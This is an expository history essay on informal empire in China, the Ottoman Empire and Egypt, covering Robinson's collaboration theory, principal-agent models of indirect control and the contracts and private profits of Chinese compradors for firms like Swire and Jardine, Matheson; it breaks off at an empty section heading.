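# Compradors, protected minorities and local intermediaries of informal empire

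## What informal empire was and why it needed local people

Informal empire is a foreign power's lasting influence over the trade, finance or policy of a country it has not annexed. In the eighteenth, nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, Britain, France and other powers exercised this kind of influence in China, the Ottoman Empire, Egypt and Morocco, largely through people native to those countries. Some were merchants who ran the Chinese side of a foreign firm's business. Others interpreted for embassies in Constantinople, traded under a consul's protection, or served as ministers in Cairo. Intermediary is the neutral word for all of them. An intermediary's foreign patron was the state, firm, consul or body of creditors that he served or that protected him.

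The tea trade at Shanghai illustrates how much foreigners had to leave to such people. Around 1870 Dyce, a newcomer from London who later wrote the memoir *The Model Settlement* (1906), had a neighbour who was a professional tea taster and whose firm staked very large sums on his judgement. First-crop tea in the Yangzi ports sold in lots of about 900 chests, each lot worth some £10,000, and a buyer might take ten lots at once, usually through a single Chinese dealer. MIT Visualizing Cultures reproduces a photograph of a tea-tasting room in Canton, with two Chinese merchants waiting for an offer on their samples.

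The taster could judge tea, but he had much less to go on in judging the dealer. They would have talked in Chinese Pidgin English, which, according to the language atlas APiCS Online, was used mainly for business between European traders and Chinese merchants. They would have settled the price in taels, a weight of silver, but Shanghai alone had two different taels and every other trading town had its own. A telegram from London took about three weeks to arrive. Tasting could not show whether the dealer was solvent, or whether he would make good a short weight discovered months later. For that the taster had to rely on someone else, who was seldom another foreigner.

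### Annexation, informal empire and ordinary trade

Attard (2022), in *Informal Empire*, traces imperial metaphors for Britain's position in the world back to the early nineteenth century. The term "informal empire" became standard, and contentious, after *The Imperialism of Free Trade* (Gallagher and Robinson, 1953) attacked the habit of measuring the British Empire by the colonies on the map, which had led historians to think that Britain lost interest in empire in the middle of the century. Gallagher and Robinson pointed out that no more than a sixth of the some £1,187 million in credit that Britain had built up abroad by 1880 lay in the formal empire. In many places outside it, British governments had used treaties, and at times warships, to get the terms their traders wanted, and annexed territory when those means failed. Gallagher and Robinson described the policy as "trade with informal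 control if possible; trade with rule when necessary".

A foreign power that annexes a territory governs it, appoints and pays its officials, and has to defend it. Under informal empire, the local ruler keeps these tasks and their cost, and the foreign power tries to settle only the matters it cares about, such as the tariff or the repayment of a loan. Gallagher and Robinson saw this as a difference of degree and thought a country could move from one to the other quite easily.

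The line between informal empire and ordinary trade is harder to draw, because both can involve a great deal of buying and selling. Two cases from the same article show the difference. Britain found the Russian grain trade extremely useful, but the Russian government refused free trade and Britain could not force it to accept. The Ottoman government did adopt a liberal trade policy under British pressure, and Britain turned to developing Ottoman grain instead. Unlike its trade with Russia, Britain's trade with the Ottoman Empire rested partly on political pressure that the Ottomans were too weak to resist.

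Historians dispute whether China belongs in the same class. Dean (1976), in *British Informal Empire*, argues that it does not, using a stricter test than most. The stronger government must apply pressure from outside the market, by threats, loans or bombardment. The weaker government must yield, to its own disadvantage, and the stronger country's subjects, or some class of them, must become richer as a result. Dean finds the last condition unmet because China's share of British imports fell from nearly 14 per cent in 1800 to about 3 per cent in 1870, and little British capital went there between those years.

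These numbers show that the treaty-port merchants were wrong to expect a vast market, but they seem to be weaker evidence about control. Dean reports that duties on tea brought in nearly a tenth of the British government's revenue between 1850 and 1870. He also reports that the treaties fixed China's tariff and so prevented it from protecting its own industries, which looks much like yielding to its own disadvantage. He lists British influence over the customs service, the courts and the training of troops as well. A foreign power can have influence that brings little profit, and it still needs local people to exercise it.

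### The legal footing

Capitulations were grants and treaties by which the Ottoman sultan gave foreigners tax and legal privileges. Langenheim (2022), in *Turkish Capitulations Begin*, traces them to *aman*, the Islamic custom by which Muslims could promise safety to outsiders who asked for it and pledged friendship in return. The early sultans granted them on their own authority to attract trade and scarce goods or to win a Christian ally, and could revoke them. The French capitulation of 1536, which followed earlier arrangements with Venice and Genoa, set customs duties at 5 per cent and let French merchants live under French law. The two sides never fully carried it out, but the Porte (the Ottoman central government) restored it in 1569, and other European states obtained their own capitulations. The system eventually reduced the sultan's sovereignty. The Treaty of Lausanne abolished it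 in 1923.

Extraterritoriality is exemption from local courts, usually with one's own consul's court hearing the case instead. The 1536 treaty granted only a partial exemption. Civil cases involving a Muslim Ottoman stayed in the Ottoman courts, though the Frenchman could have advice from his consulate, and criminal charges went to the grand vizier or his agent instead of the ordinary judges. In China, the Western powers demanded the exemption after the first Opium War (1839–42) because they found Chinese justice repugnant. Because the exemption depended on a person's legal status, not location, a foreign state could also extend it to people born under the local ruler. A local subject under a foreign state's legal protection was called a protégé.

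In a consular court, a foreign consul judged cases involving his country's nationals and protégés. Under the treaty of 1536, French consuls heard all civil and criminal cases between French subjects, and Ottoman officials would enforce the judgment if the French asked. Three centuries later, the British at Shanghai had a supreme court with a chief judge and a police magistrate, while many other states, as Dyce recalls, simply had a merchant as their representative. Foreigners could not use a consular court against a Chinese debtor, who was outside the consul's jurisdiction. In 1864 British diplomats got around this by pressing the Chinese government into creating the Shanghai Mixed Court. A Chinese magistrate presided in name, but foreign assessors sat as co-judges when a Westerner sued a Chinese person and in cases between Chinese residents of the port.

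A treaty port was a city that a government had agreed by treaty, usually after a defeat or under threat of one, to open to foreign trade and residence. *China's Foreign Trade and Investment, 1800–1950* (Keller and Shiue, 2020) describes the much tighter system that treaty ports replaced in China. From 1757 the ruling Qing dynasty confined Western traders to Canton, where they had to deal with a guild of state-appointed merchants. The guild merchants handled the foreigners' customs duties and were responsible for the conduct of foreign crews, and foreigners were not allowed to approach Chinese officials directly. The Treaty of Nanjing, which ended the first Opium War in 1842, opened five ports: Canton, Amoy (Xiamen), Foochow (Fuzhou), Ningpo (Ningbo) and Shanghai. The treaty settlement also fixed a low tariff and abolished the guild system.

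That last change meant that foreign merchants had to find their own go-betweens, which the British had perhaps not thought through. The guild merchants had filled that role, but they answered to the Chinese state. Without them, a foreign merchant could deal with anyone he liked, but in four cities he knew nobody.

### What foreigners lacked

Foreigners' most obvious need was for help with language. Pidgin was enough to bargain over tea, but it was little help with a written contract in Chinese or a petition to the Porte. Foreign embassies at Constantinople relied on dragomans, interpreters who also negotiated and gathered information, and the Ottoman state also had dragomans. An ambassador who could not read the original could not easily check a dragoman's version, so he had to rely on the dragoman's judgement as well.

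Foreign merchants could learn a vocabulary faster than they could learn whose credit was good. *From Canton to the Coast*, a study of the tea trade between China and the United States for the Business History Conference, found that American and Chinese merchants had used promissory notes and bills of exchange since early in the century. After the financial panic of 1837, the war, and the move to unfamiliar ports, they lost confidence in one another and for some years fell back on silver and barter. A promissory note is worth only as much as the signer's credit, and after 1842 foreign merchants did not know the people who were signing. In China, the comprador supplied this knowledge. He was a Chinese merchant under contract to manage a foreign firm's dealings with Chinese staff, traders and banks. Cox and Chan's *The changing nature of Sino-foreign business relationships, 1842–1941* calls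 him the key link between foreign firms and the Chinese economy from the start of the treaty-port era to the revolution of 1911.

Foreign merchants in China also relied on local agents to buy goods in the interior. Treaty rights of residence covered the ports, but tea and silk came from the country behind them. When British missionaries asked for an unrestricted right to live inland, British officials refused because they believed it would do more harm than good. Chinese agents needed no treaty to travel inland and buy. Protégés in the Ottoman Empire and Morocco, many of whom were Christians or Jews, were similarly useful because they had local market connections as well as a foreigner's legal protection.

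The hardest thing to bring from abroad was authority. Dyce recalls the dismay among foreigners in Shanghai when news of the Franco-Prussian War arrived in August 1870. The foreign houses had just shipped thousands of bales of silk at record prices, and France was the main buyer. The Chinese Silk Guild met, decided what to do within an hour or two, and the next morning took back every sample bale from the foreign houses. Nobody sold any silk for two months, and when business resumed the price had hardly fallen. The guild's action happened to save the foreigners from a panic, but they had no part in the decision, and even with their treaty rights they could not have ordered the guild to sell.

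Only people whom others already obeyed could give such orders, so foreign patrons sought out rulers, ministers and the leading commercial classes. Gallagher and Robinson list the readiness of local rulers to "collaborate" among the factors that decided how tight British control had to be. Robinson later built a theory on this cooperation, using the word without moral judgement. Gallagher and Robinson argue that in Argentina and Brazil, the classes who lived off foreign trade worked in local politics to preserve the conditions for it, so Britain had little need to intervene. In tropical Africa, the British found few large, strong states to work through. Gallagher and Robinson give this and the challenge from rival powers as reasons why Britain turned to formal rule there.

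### Four questions about any intermediary

A comprador in Shanghai and a minister in Cairo did very different daily work, but asking the same questions about each makes their positions comparable.

1. What did the intermediary supply? It might be a translation, a judgement about who could pay, a purchase upcountry, or a government's consent.
2. What did he receive? Salary and commission were often the smaller part. Legal protection could be worth more, since it changed which court could try a man and what taxes he owed.
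3. What held him to his patron? A contract might do it, or a debt, or a protection that the consul could withdraw. The Latin American trading classes had no such tie to Britain, and their own income was enough to keep them in line.
4. What could he do if he left? A man whose standing came from a consul's certificate had little to fall back on without it. A merchant with capital and customers of his own could go into business for himself, and Dean notes that from the mid-1860s Chinese compradors were handling more and more of the China trade at the expense of British merchants.

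The khedive, Egypt's hereditary ruler under nominal Ottoman sovereignty, is a fair test of the questions. He supplied a government that Egyptians obeyed and that could tax them to pay foreign creditors, and he received loans. By the 1870s the loans had wrecked Egypt's finances, the debt bound him to his lenders, and Britain and France had set up joint control over the country's money. Whether he could have left the arrangement hardly mattered, because he lost the ability to supply such a government. Foreign control provoked hostility to Europeans, Arabi Pasha led a revolt in 1881, and the khedive's government could no longer safeguard either the Suez Canal or the debt. British troops occupied the country in 1882. The British cabinet meant to restore the khedive's authority and withdraw, but the troops stayed because, according to Gallagher and Robinson, the expedition had so crushed the structure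 of Egyptian rule that only British force could hold it up.

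## The bargain between a foreign power and its local agents

Britain sent troops to Egypt when the khedive's government could no longer protect the canal or the debt. Ronald Robinson thought informal empire was always vulnerable to this kind of failure. His essay "Non-European Foundations of European Imperialism" (1972) sets out his theory of collaboration, which Attard describes as the concept that made both formal and informal empire "operational". Earlier theories had mostly looked to Europe for the causes of empire. In *Cooperation and Empire*, a volume of case studies that revisits Robinson's theory, Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues say he held that local people helped to create, preserve and eventually dissolve empires.

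### Two bargains

In Robinson's account, a member of the local elite who works with foreigners has to keep two bargains at once. In one, the foreigners can offer him trade, loans, weapons or backing against his rivals, and he offers things they cannot easily produce themselves, such as a low tariff that customs officers actually apply or regular payments on a loan.

The local agent's other bargain is with his own society. Landowners, clergy, soldiers and taxpayers obey him as long as they get something in return, such as offices, order, or the defence of their property and religion. Everything he offers the foreigners depends on this obedience. For example, a minister can promise bondholders the proceeds of a tax only because people will pay it when he asks.

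If the foreigners press for more, their local agent has to take more from his own people or give less back, and some of them stop obeying him. This makes him less useful to the foreigners, who may take his failure to deliver for bad faith and press harder, eventually ruining him even if he agrees to every demand.

The foreign power must then either give up the interests it was protecting or rule directly. Direct rule still requires local clerks, soldiers and tax collectors, and Robinson's theory covers them too. If they also stop cooperating, the foreign power has little choice but to leave. Robinson asked how "a handful of European pro-consuls" had managed the societies of Africa and Asia, and how small nationalist elites later persuaded them to go. His answer to both questions was collaboration. In Egypt, the British turned to occupation in 1882 and faced a withdrawal of cooperation in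 1919. Bührer and colleagues argue that colonial states lost touch with their subjects by replacing chiefs with bureaucracies in the late nineteenth century, and they count this among the main causes of decolonisation.

### When an intermediary stays and when he leaves

The theory can be restated as a problem of incentives. An intermediary goes on serving as long as

R + P − L ≥ A

where R is his reward, P is what the patron's protection is worth to him, L is the local cost of serving, and A is the value of his best alternative. The local cost covers whatever his service costs him among his own people: gifts to quiet his rivals, a marriage alliance that falls through, the risk of a mob at his house.

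A hypothetical provincial governor keeps a port open to foreign merchants. The numbers here are invented and share one unit. His patron gives him 60 in reward and 30 in protection, and he loses 25 locally by serving, which leaves him 65. Retiring to his estates would be worth 40, so he stays. The patron then demands that he also collect an unpopular new tax for foreign bondholders, which raises his local loss to 55.

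| Situation | Reward | Protection | Local cost | Value of serving | Best alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original terms | 60 | 30 | 25 | 65 | 40 | Stays |
| New tax | 60 | 30 | 55 | 35 | 40 | Leaves |
| New tax, with a public pay rise | 70 | 30 | 70 | 30 | 40 | Leaves |
| New tax, with a threat to his estates | 60 | 30 | 55 | 35 | 20 | Stays |

An extra 10 in pay would have kept the governor if nobody had known about it. In the third row everybody knows, people call him the foreigners' man, and he loses more from the raise than he gains. In the fourth row, the patron threatens to burn his estates if he resigns, so he stays, although he is much worse off than under the original terms. We can therefore use the inequality to tell whether a man will serve, but not whether he does so freely.

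It also leaves out whether the intermediary can still deliver. By 1882 the khedive could no longer provide a government that Egyptians obeyed, however willing he may have been to keep cooperating. In Robinson's theory, heavy pressure can destroy an intermediary's ability to deliver as well as his willingness, and the patron may not find out which he has lost until a payment is missed.

### When the patron cannot see the work

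The patron often would not have known whether the governor was doing his job, although the discussion so far has assumed that he did. If raiders rob a warehouse, the governor may have neglected his patrols, or he may have patrolled diligently and been unlucky. The economists Padró i Miquel and Yared (2012) modeled this problem mathematically in *The Political Economy of Indirect Control*.

The patron in their model is a government that wants to limit disturbances, such as riots, raids or tax evasion. In each period, it can leave the job to a local intermediary, who decides in private whether to make an effort. Effort is a burden to him and makes large disturbances less likely without ruling them out. The patron can instead intervene and do the job itself, choosing how much force to use. Force beyond the minimum hurts both sides and does nothing further to prevent disturbances.

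Both sides are better off when the intermediary works and the patron stays away than when the patron intervenes. But the intermediary would do even better if he made no effort and the patron still stayed away. Neither side can commit to how it will act later, and the patron would rather intervene than rely on an intermediary who does nothing. If they dealt with each other only once, the intermediary would have no reason to work, and the patron, expecting this, would intervene immediately.

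When they deal with each other repeatedly, they can do better. The patron stays away as long as disturbances remain below a certain size. After a larger one, it intervenes harshly for a while, then withdraws and lets the intermediary start again. The intermediary makes the effort if

β(q − r)(V − W) ≥ η

Here η is the cost of effort. The chance that disturbances stay below the threshold is q if the agent works and r if he does not. V is the value to him of his future while the patron cooperates, W is its value under punishment, and β is the weight he gives to the next period relative to this one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that β is close to 1, η is 10, and effort raises the chance of a quiet year from 70 to 90 per cent. Punishment then has to leave him about 50 worse off, because reducing the chance of losing 50 by 20 percentage points is worth 10.

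Even an intermediary who always works has a one in ten chance of a bad year, and the patron will punish him for it. In the basic model, once the cycle of interventions has begun, the best arrangement has the intermediary working whenever the patron leaves him alone. Each intervention therefore punishes him for bad luck, and the patron could work this out. It has to intervene anyway, because an intermediary who saw it hold back would stop working.

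The interventions are temporary because the patron cannot commit to intervening forever. If it could, it would threaten to do so and would need to carry out the threat less often. Without that commitment, the threat is not believable, because harsh measures are worthwhile only if a working intermediary is in place afterwards. Cooperation has to resume sooner when the measures are harsher.

Force is not always necessary, however. Padró i Miquel and Yared extend the model to let the patron pay the intermediary, and find that if both sides are patient enough, they may settle into an arrangement without interventions. The patron pays while things are quiet and may stop paying after a large disturbance. Whether they reach this arrangement or the cycle of force depends partly on how many large disturbances happen along the way. Ease of replacement has a stronger effect, because a patron that can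 easily find another intermediary just as good uses only dismissal as punishment. A consul could presumably replace a protected merchant more easily than Britain could replace a ruling dynasty, so one would expect patrons to use military force mostly against rulers.

The two economists discuss three historical cases, which are the early Roman Empire, Israel's dealings with the Palestinian Authority, and Russia's with Chechnya. Client rulers guarded much of Rome's frontier, so Rome needed fewer legions there. Judea needed no Roman troops under King Herod, but up to three legions later. On the Rhine, the Cherusci under Arminius, a tribal noble with Roman citizenship, destroyed three legions in AD 9. Rome responded with a brutal campaign in AD 14–16. The emperor Tiberius then recalled his general and went back to managing the tribes through their leaders. More raids and punitive expeditions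 followed in 21, 42 and 50.

The alternation of force and withdrawal fits the model well, but Arminius does not, because he led the revolt and Rome therefore knew he had not been trying to prevent it. The paper's cases were also chosen as illustrations, so they cannot show how often indirect control follows this pattern.

The model and Robinson's theory predict different results when effort becomes more burdensome for the intermediary, perhaps because he has to antagonise a rival faction. In the model, interventions become harsher, more frequent and shorter. In Robinson's theory, the patron can lose its intermediary altogether. They differ because the intermediary in the model cannot resign, and because past interventions do not change how burdensome his effort is. A real punitive expedition would probably make the next year's cooperation harder to justify at home. Padró i Miquel and Yared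 acknowledge that their model cannot explain how indirect control begins or ends, and that wars of decolonisation fit it poorly. Robinson's theory is more useful on those questions, though it cannot be used to calculate when the collaboration will end.

### Whose support the patron buys

Robinson's second bargain is with a whole society, but a foreign patron usually backs one faction within it. In *Indirect Rule*, the political scientist David Lake defines indirect rule as an exchange in which an allied group inside a client state adopts the policies a dominant state prefers, in return for the dominant state's support. He expects this arrangement where governing this way takes few resources and the dominant state has a lot at risk in specific assets, meaning those that would lose much of their value if the relationship ended.

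Lake's evidence comes from US relations with Central America and the Caribbean in the early twentieth century, Western Europe after 1945, and the Arab Middle East since 1979. Fordham, reviewing the book, points out that the dominant state may have to spend heavily to keep its allies in power, and that they may drag it into quarrels it does not want. Foreign support leaves the faction out of power worse off, which makes it hostile to the dominant state as well as to its local rivals.

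Part of the local cost in the inequality comes from the patron's own help, since each loan or arms shipment that keeps one faction in office gives the other a reason to attack it as a foreign client. Fordham finds this mechanism persuasive, but thinks that the case studies also show other processes at work and that resistance to American power took quite different forms in different places.

### Objections to the theory

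One objection to Robinson's theory of collaboration is that it is a truism, because no empire could send out enough governors and tax collectors to run everything without local people. Bührer and colleagues concede that this may be right to some extent, but answer that most historians before Robinson had ignored the subject. They also note that the theory, unlike his 1953 article with Gallagher, did not provoke intense debate.

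The link between the two bargains is not obvious. *The foundations of European Expansion and Dominion* (2010) offers a rival explanation, which treats imperialism as a response to disparities of power. Where one side is much stronger, somebody will try to exploit the disparity, and motives are secondary. On that view alone, one might expect a patron to get more as its lead grows. Robinson's theory implies that the patron can press its advantage too far and end up with less. Historians can test this if they can identify excessive pressure separately from the intermediary's collapse. If they infer that the pressure was excessive only because the intermediary fell, the theory fits any outcome and therefore predicts nothing.

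Robinson may have meant the word "collaboration" neutrally, but Bührer and colleagues point out that German and French readers associate it with the Nazi occupation of Europe. In former colonies, writers have used it to accuse people of betraying nations that often did not yet exist. The word can also make an arrangement look more voluntary than it was. Imperial officials liked to collect statements of consent from local representatives, and frequently got them by coercion.

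The volume's editors therefore prefer "cooperation" for most cases, though they warn that it can sound too friendly. When cooperation failed, colonial states usually tried to enforce it with violence. The editors do not think even "forced cooperation" adequately describes slavery. They also extend the theory beyond Robinson's elites to clerks, soldiers, interpreters, teachers and women, whose motives and room to bargain varied widely.

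Two of their cases show why a single label is inadequate. The Nizam of Hyderabad, the ruler of a formally independent state in southern India, wanted British troops to help him against his Indian rivals. The British supplied them to gain a place in regional politics. His alternatives got worse during the bargain, and once he depended on the troops, the British used them to control him. In Iraq, Britain chose Faisal as king in 1921 partly because he had no real power base there and so would presumably depend on British advice. He used his position between the British and the Iraqis to build his own power, and the expected cooperation became a struggle.

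Robinson's theory gives local people a part in building empires, but it does not require shifting the blame onto them. An empire that needed a governor's help may still have set the terms or threatened his estates, and a patron that uses force to worsen a man's alternatives is responsible for doing so. Some intermediaries did have a real choice, though. Bührer and colleagues reserve the harsher word "collaboration" for people who served an empire voluntarily, knowing that it would profoundly change or destroy the local order. Their example is Ghulam Husain Khan, whose family had served the Mughal and Bengal governments and who offered his services to the British in the 1770s. He described how misgovernment and corruption by East India Company officials were draining Bengal's wealth, at the expense of the nobility and ordinary people.

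## How compradors ran the Chinese side of foreign firms

Compradors' bargains with their foreign patrons are easier to examine than those of rulers or governors, because the firms put many of the terms in writing. A contract set out what the firm paid its comprador and which losses he had to cover, but it was much less help to the firm in finding out what he was doing.

The word "comprador" comes from the Portuguese for "buyer". In Canton and Macao before the first Opium War, compradors were servants who bought provisions for foreign merchants. They needed a government licence, and the state-appointed guild had to vouch for them. According to *Cantonese Compradors*, William Hunter, a merchant of the period, said that compradors also tested silver, kept the household accounts, hired cooks and coolies, interpreted, and sometimes mediated with Chinese merchants.

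After the guild was abolished, compradors became private agents of the foreign firms. They took over some of the guild merchants' work, including vouching for Chinese traders who did business with foreigners. Some guild merchants went into tea or silk on their own. One of them, Wu Jianzhang, became the *daotai* at Shanghai, the local official the foreign consuls had to negotiate with.

Foreign firms knew nobody in the new ports, so they took people with them. Russell & Co., the leading American house in China, brought its Cantonese compradors north to Shanghai, and *Russell and Company in Shanghai, 1843-1891* (He 2011) counts this as a key part of the firm's expansion. A Cantonese comprador was also new to Shanghai, but he could recruit staff through family and home district. He ran them from his own office inside the firm's building, and people called this a business within a business.

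### The terms of employment

A new comprador first had to find someone to stand surety for him. In the early years a good reputation was enough, but from the 1850s an existing comprador usually had to pledge money against any losses the new man caused. The will of Wong Kong, comprador to Smith, Archer & Co. in Hong Kong, allowed his trustees to stand surety for up to $5,000 for any of his sons who became a comprador. While the surety lasted, they would hold back the same amount of the son's inheritance and pay him only the income from it.

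The surety gave the guarantor a reason to choose carefully, and it kept jobs within families and circles of men from the same district. One family held the comprador's post at the Shanghai house of the British firm Jardine, Matheson & Co. for about half a century (Hao 1970, *A “New Class” in China's Treaty Ports*). But the sums guaranteed were small beside the business compradors handled. A dollar was worth much less than a pound, so a $5,000 surety would not have covered even one £10,000 lot of tea.

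The comprador received a fixed salary. Cox, Huang and Metcalfe (2003), in *Compradors, Firm Architecture and the ‘Reinvention’ of British Trading Companies*, think he took it largely for the protection that came with being a foreigner's employee, since he was really a merchant doing business on the firm's behalf. An incident at Shanghai in 1851 shows how useful such protection could be. Customs boats seized a cargo of lead belonging to Russell & Co., and two Chinese boatmen who worked for the firm were arrested. Chinese officials complained that the boats carrying the lead had not gone to the customs jetty for inspection. John Griswold, a partner in the firm and the American vice-consul, demanded the boatmen's release and threatened to break off relations. Wu Jianzhang let them go. Sibing He sees this as an attempt to extend Americans' extraterritorial privileges to their Chinese employees,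 which would have given them a status similar to the one Ottoman merchants bought from foreign consuls.

Chinese merchants could benefit from foreign status without working for a foreign firm. Some avoided China's internal taxes by moving their own goods under a foreigner's name, using transit passes meant for foreign trade, even if the foreigner had no part in the business.

On top of his salary the comprador earned a commission, traditionally a percentage of gross sales. This encouraged him to sell as much as he could, but gave him no reason to keep the firm's costs down. When the British trading company John Swire & Sons began to sell sugar candy in cartons in 1922, it instead offered its Shanghai comprador a quarter of the net profit, so that he would lose money if the packing cost too much. Its managers also wanted the retail price printed on every carton, because customers would not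 pay 11 cents for something marked 10.

In return, the comprador hired all the Chinese staff and answered for their honesty. The American merchant Augustine Heard Jr., whom Hao quotes, wrote that the foreigner "had no means of ascertaining the character of his Chinese servants" and relied completely on the comprador's choice. Heard made the remark in a manuscript called "The Poisoning in Hongkong", so he may have had poisoning in mind as well as theft. The arrangement spared the firm from vetting its staff, but the clerks, warehousemen and cashiers owed their jobs to the comprador, so the firm could hardly rely on them to tell it whether he was cheating.

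He was also liable when Chinese customers failed to meet their obligations. At Swire, the comprador had to compensate the firm in full, even if he had acted honestly, so he could lose many times his commission on the sale.

The contract usually also restricted his private business. Swire's required him to be "just and faithful to the Firm" and to take up no other business or speculation without written consent. Cox and Chan point out that such clauses were hard to enforce and that enforcing them might do harm. The most productive compradors tended to be established merchants with their own businesses and connections, and they would have been much less useful without them.

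### A sale of cloth and a purchase of tea

Suppose a Chinese dealer in Shanghai wants to buy 10,000 taels' worth of British cotton cloth but will have no silver until he has resold it. The figures in this example are invented.

1. The dealer goes to the comprador, who brings him to the firm and interprets while they agree on a price.
2. The dealer offers an order on a native bank, one of the small Chinese banks in the port. The bank promises to pay 10,000 taels in ten days and will collect from the dealer later.
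3. The foreign manager knows nothing about the bank. The comprador does, and guarantees the payment.
4. The firm hands over the cloth.
5. Ten days later the comprador's staff collect the silver, test it and pay it in. If the bank cannot pay, the comprador owes the firm 10,000 taels.

The native bank has given the dealer credit, and the firm has in effect given the bank ten days' credit, but the comprador bears the risk of default. At 2 per cent, his commission on a 10,000-tael sale is 200 taels. He breaks even if one order in fifty fails and he recovers nothing from it. If he knows the banks well enough that only one in two hundred fails, he loses an average of 50 taels a sale and keeps 150. A foreign manager choosing the banks himself might see one in twenty fail and lose an average of 500 taels a sale, so paying the comprador 200 is a good deal for him. Cox and Chan compare this part of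 the comprador's pay to an insurance premium. The comprador could sell the insurance cheaply because he knew more about the risk than the firm did.

From the 1870s, the Hongkong and Shanghai Bank and other Western banks made short-term "chop loans" to native banks, with the Western banks' own compradors guaranteeing repayment. A foreign bank might therefore lend the silver that paid a foreign firm for its cloth. Neither could judge the Chinese bank between them, so each relied on a comprador's guarantee. These guarantees would have worked well when one bank failed through its own mistakes, but if a bad season brought down several banks at once, compradors all over the port would have had to pay at the same time.

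Buying tea inland put the firm's money at risk much earlier. The comprador, or another agent the firm trusted, took silver or sometimes opium to the producing districts and made contracts with Chinese merchants there. Until the tea arrived, the firm's only security was his word and his guarantor's pledge. It also relied on him to report the price truthfully. If he paid 18 taels a picul (about 60 kilograms) for 500 piculs but reported paying 20, he kept 1,000 taels, whereas a 1 per cent commission on the reported price would have earned him 100.

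Contemporaries called this kind of gain "squeeze". The firm could avoid the false report by contracting with the comprador as an independent merchant to deliver tea at a fixed price. He would then keep any margin openly and bear the loss if prices rose inland. But the firm would then be buying from another trader, and would have less reason to keep him on its payroll.

### Employees who became competitors

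Cox and Chan put the number of compradors in the early treaty-port years at around 250. One American firm, Augustine Heard & Co., employed 24 of them during the 1850s and 1860s. Hao's 1970 book, the most complete account in English, covers the period up to 1890 and draws mainly on the records of Heard, Russell, and Jardine, Matheson. Because these were large trading houses, their records should be a better guide to the compradors with the most business than to those at small firms.

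Any count also depends on when a man stopped being a comprador. Many who had made money left their firms but continued to act for them as commission agents, and people often still called them compradors. Butterfield & Swire, Swire's agent in the Far East, had only five general compradors at Shanghai and three at Hong Kong in its whole history, but it also had compradors in its smaller branches and others who dealt only with shipping, warehouses or insurance.

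Compradors who left foreign firms took their customers and inland suppliers with them. They had already moved into grading, sorting and the first stages of processing exports, and in time they took control of much of the import trade. The economic historian Thomas Rawski argues that Chinese merchants, not foreign firms, already dominated treaty-port commerce between 1860 and 1875. In his view, Western firms in ports such as Shanghai were ineffectual on their own and depended on compradors to deal with other Chinese merchants.

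The foreign firms' later retreat from trade fits the argument that Chinese merchants had taken it over. Jardine, Matheson gave up much of its direct trading during the 1870s and turned to shipping and financial services. Butterfield & Swire lost money on trade for most of the last three decades of the century and abandoned it in 1902. Losses alone don't prove the argument, since competition among foreign firms could also have caused them. The cotton trade is stronger evidence, because by 1902 British importers in Shanghai, Hong Kong and Tientsin (Tianjin) were little more than commission agents for the Chinese cotton guilds, nearly the reverse of the original arrangement.

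The Chinese dominated buying and selling in the ports but not the whole economy, because foreign firms kept their ships, banks and treaty privileges. Still, their dominance of trade makes it hard to see compradors simply as the foreigners' servants. The historian Kaori Abe similarly finds that compradors in Hong Kong took an active part in building the colony's economy and society. Some also invested their profits in steamships and factories.

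### Sugar, coal and private profits

A firm's books could show a comprador's salary and commission, but often not the rest of his income. The Mok family, Butterfield & Swire's compradors in Hong Kong, are an exception because Mok Ying Kui, a former assistant comprador, wrote a memoir. His father, Mok Chou Cheung, and brother, Mok Kan Sang, had both held the chief post. Cox and colleagues use the memoir for details missing from the company's archive. Its figures for the larger profits are therefore a relative's estimates, though he was well placed to know how the money came in.

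Most of it came from sugar. Swire's refinery in Hong Kong began production in 1884, and the comprador's office sold much of its output. When the market was rising, the office bought sugar from the refinery in the names of various companies and resold it at a much higher price. When the market was slack, it went back to selling on commission as the firm's agent. This let the Moks keep much of the gain from a boom while leaving Swire with most of the risk of a slump.

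Mok Chou Cheung also had a firm in Canton that stored sugar. Prices there were low from December to March, while the local factories were producing, and usually peaked in June, as bakers prepared for the Mid-Autumn Festival. They rose again in October and November, the main season for weddings. According to the memoir, he ordinarily made a profit of several thousand Hong Kong dollars a month, but made tens of thousands on a single transaction when he held sugar for a better price.

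Mok was as resourceful with sugar water, a by-product that brewers used to make rice wine and soy sauce. When Cantonese dealers boycotted it to get a lower price, he built a large storage pool in Canton and recruited new dealers to defeat the boycott. He also told Swire that the boycott would force it to cut the price by 20 per cent, then bought all the sugar water at the discount and resold it at the full market price. If the memoir is right, Swire depended on him both to break the boycott and to report how serious it was.

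Mok Kan Sang, who took over in 1917, did even better. In his first two years he built up a stock of 80,000 to 100,000 bags of sugar. European governments eased their price controls after the First World War, and the price of sugar rose tenfold. Mok's brother estimated the profit at HK$5–6 million, of which Mok spent more than a million on a mansion.

Mok Kan Sang's downfall came over sugar bags. His father had set up a company that made the bags and sold them to the refinery at an inflated price. In 1928 Butterfield & Swire claimed HK$800,000 from Mok for bags bought above the market price between 1920 and 1925, and he settled in 1929 for HK$250,000. The firm could compare what it had paid for the bags with their market price. It would have had more trouble proving its losses on the sugar, because it had accepted the prices at which the sugar was sold.

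Swire's managers had suspected for years that compradors were earning more than they admitted. In 1921 the Shanghai office wrote to London that its comprador, Chun Shut Kai, probably made 25 per cent on hiring coolies, although he reported 10. London replied that if he had helped the refinery to prosper, there was "no earthly reason why he should not prosper with it". The refinery was doing very well at the time. Managers could more easily tolerate a comprador's hidden income when the firm was also making money, but they then had little reason to find out how large it was.

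A comprador could use private trade to help his firm as well as to cheat it. Liu Hongsheng was the Shanghai comprador of the Kailan Mining Administration, a coal company under British management. Kailan's share of the city's coal market rose from about 15 per cent in 1912 to more than half in 1920. Cox and Chan attribute this partly to the city's growth and partly to the network of dealers that Liu built. He guaranteed these dealers' debts to the company and secretly invested in some of them, with stakes in five partnerships by 1925.

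The investments gave Liu a profit on both sides of the sale, but they also gave him inside knowledge of businesses whose debts he would have to pay if they failed. A rule against private trade would have removed one of his best ways to manage the risk the company had put on him. Kailan objected that the dealers stood between it and the final customers and upset its regional pricing. In 1923 it put a British employee who knew some Chinese in charge of a new sales department. He visited the markets, inspected some dealers' books, and began to see how far Liu was involved.

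The company still needed Liu's network, so instead of dismissing him it made him a partner in a new sales agency, which opened in 1925. Kailan took half the shares, and Liu and a leading coal dealer split the rest. Kailan set the price, the quantities and the accounting rules. In return, it took over Liu's bad debts, promised him a basic profit and released him from guaranteeing the dealers. He continued to deal with them, which led to legal action in the 1930s, and the company dissolved the agency in 1939.

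### How firms replaced their compradors

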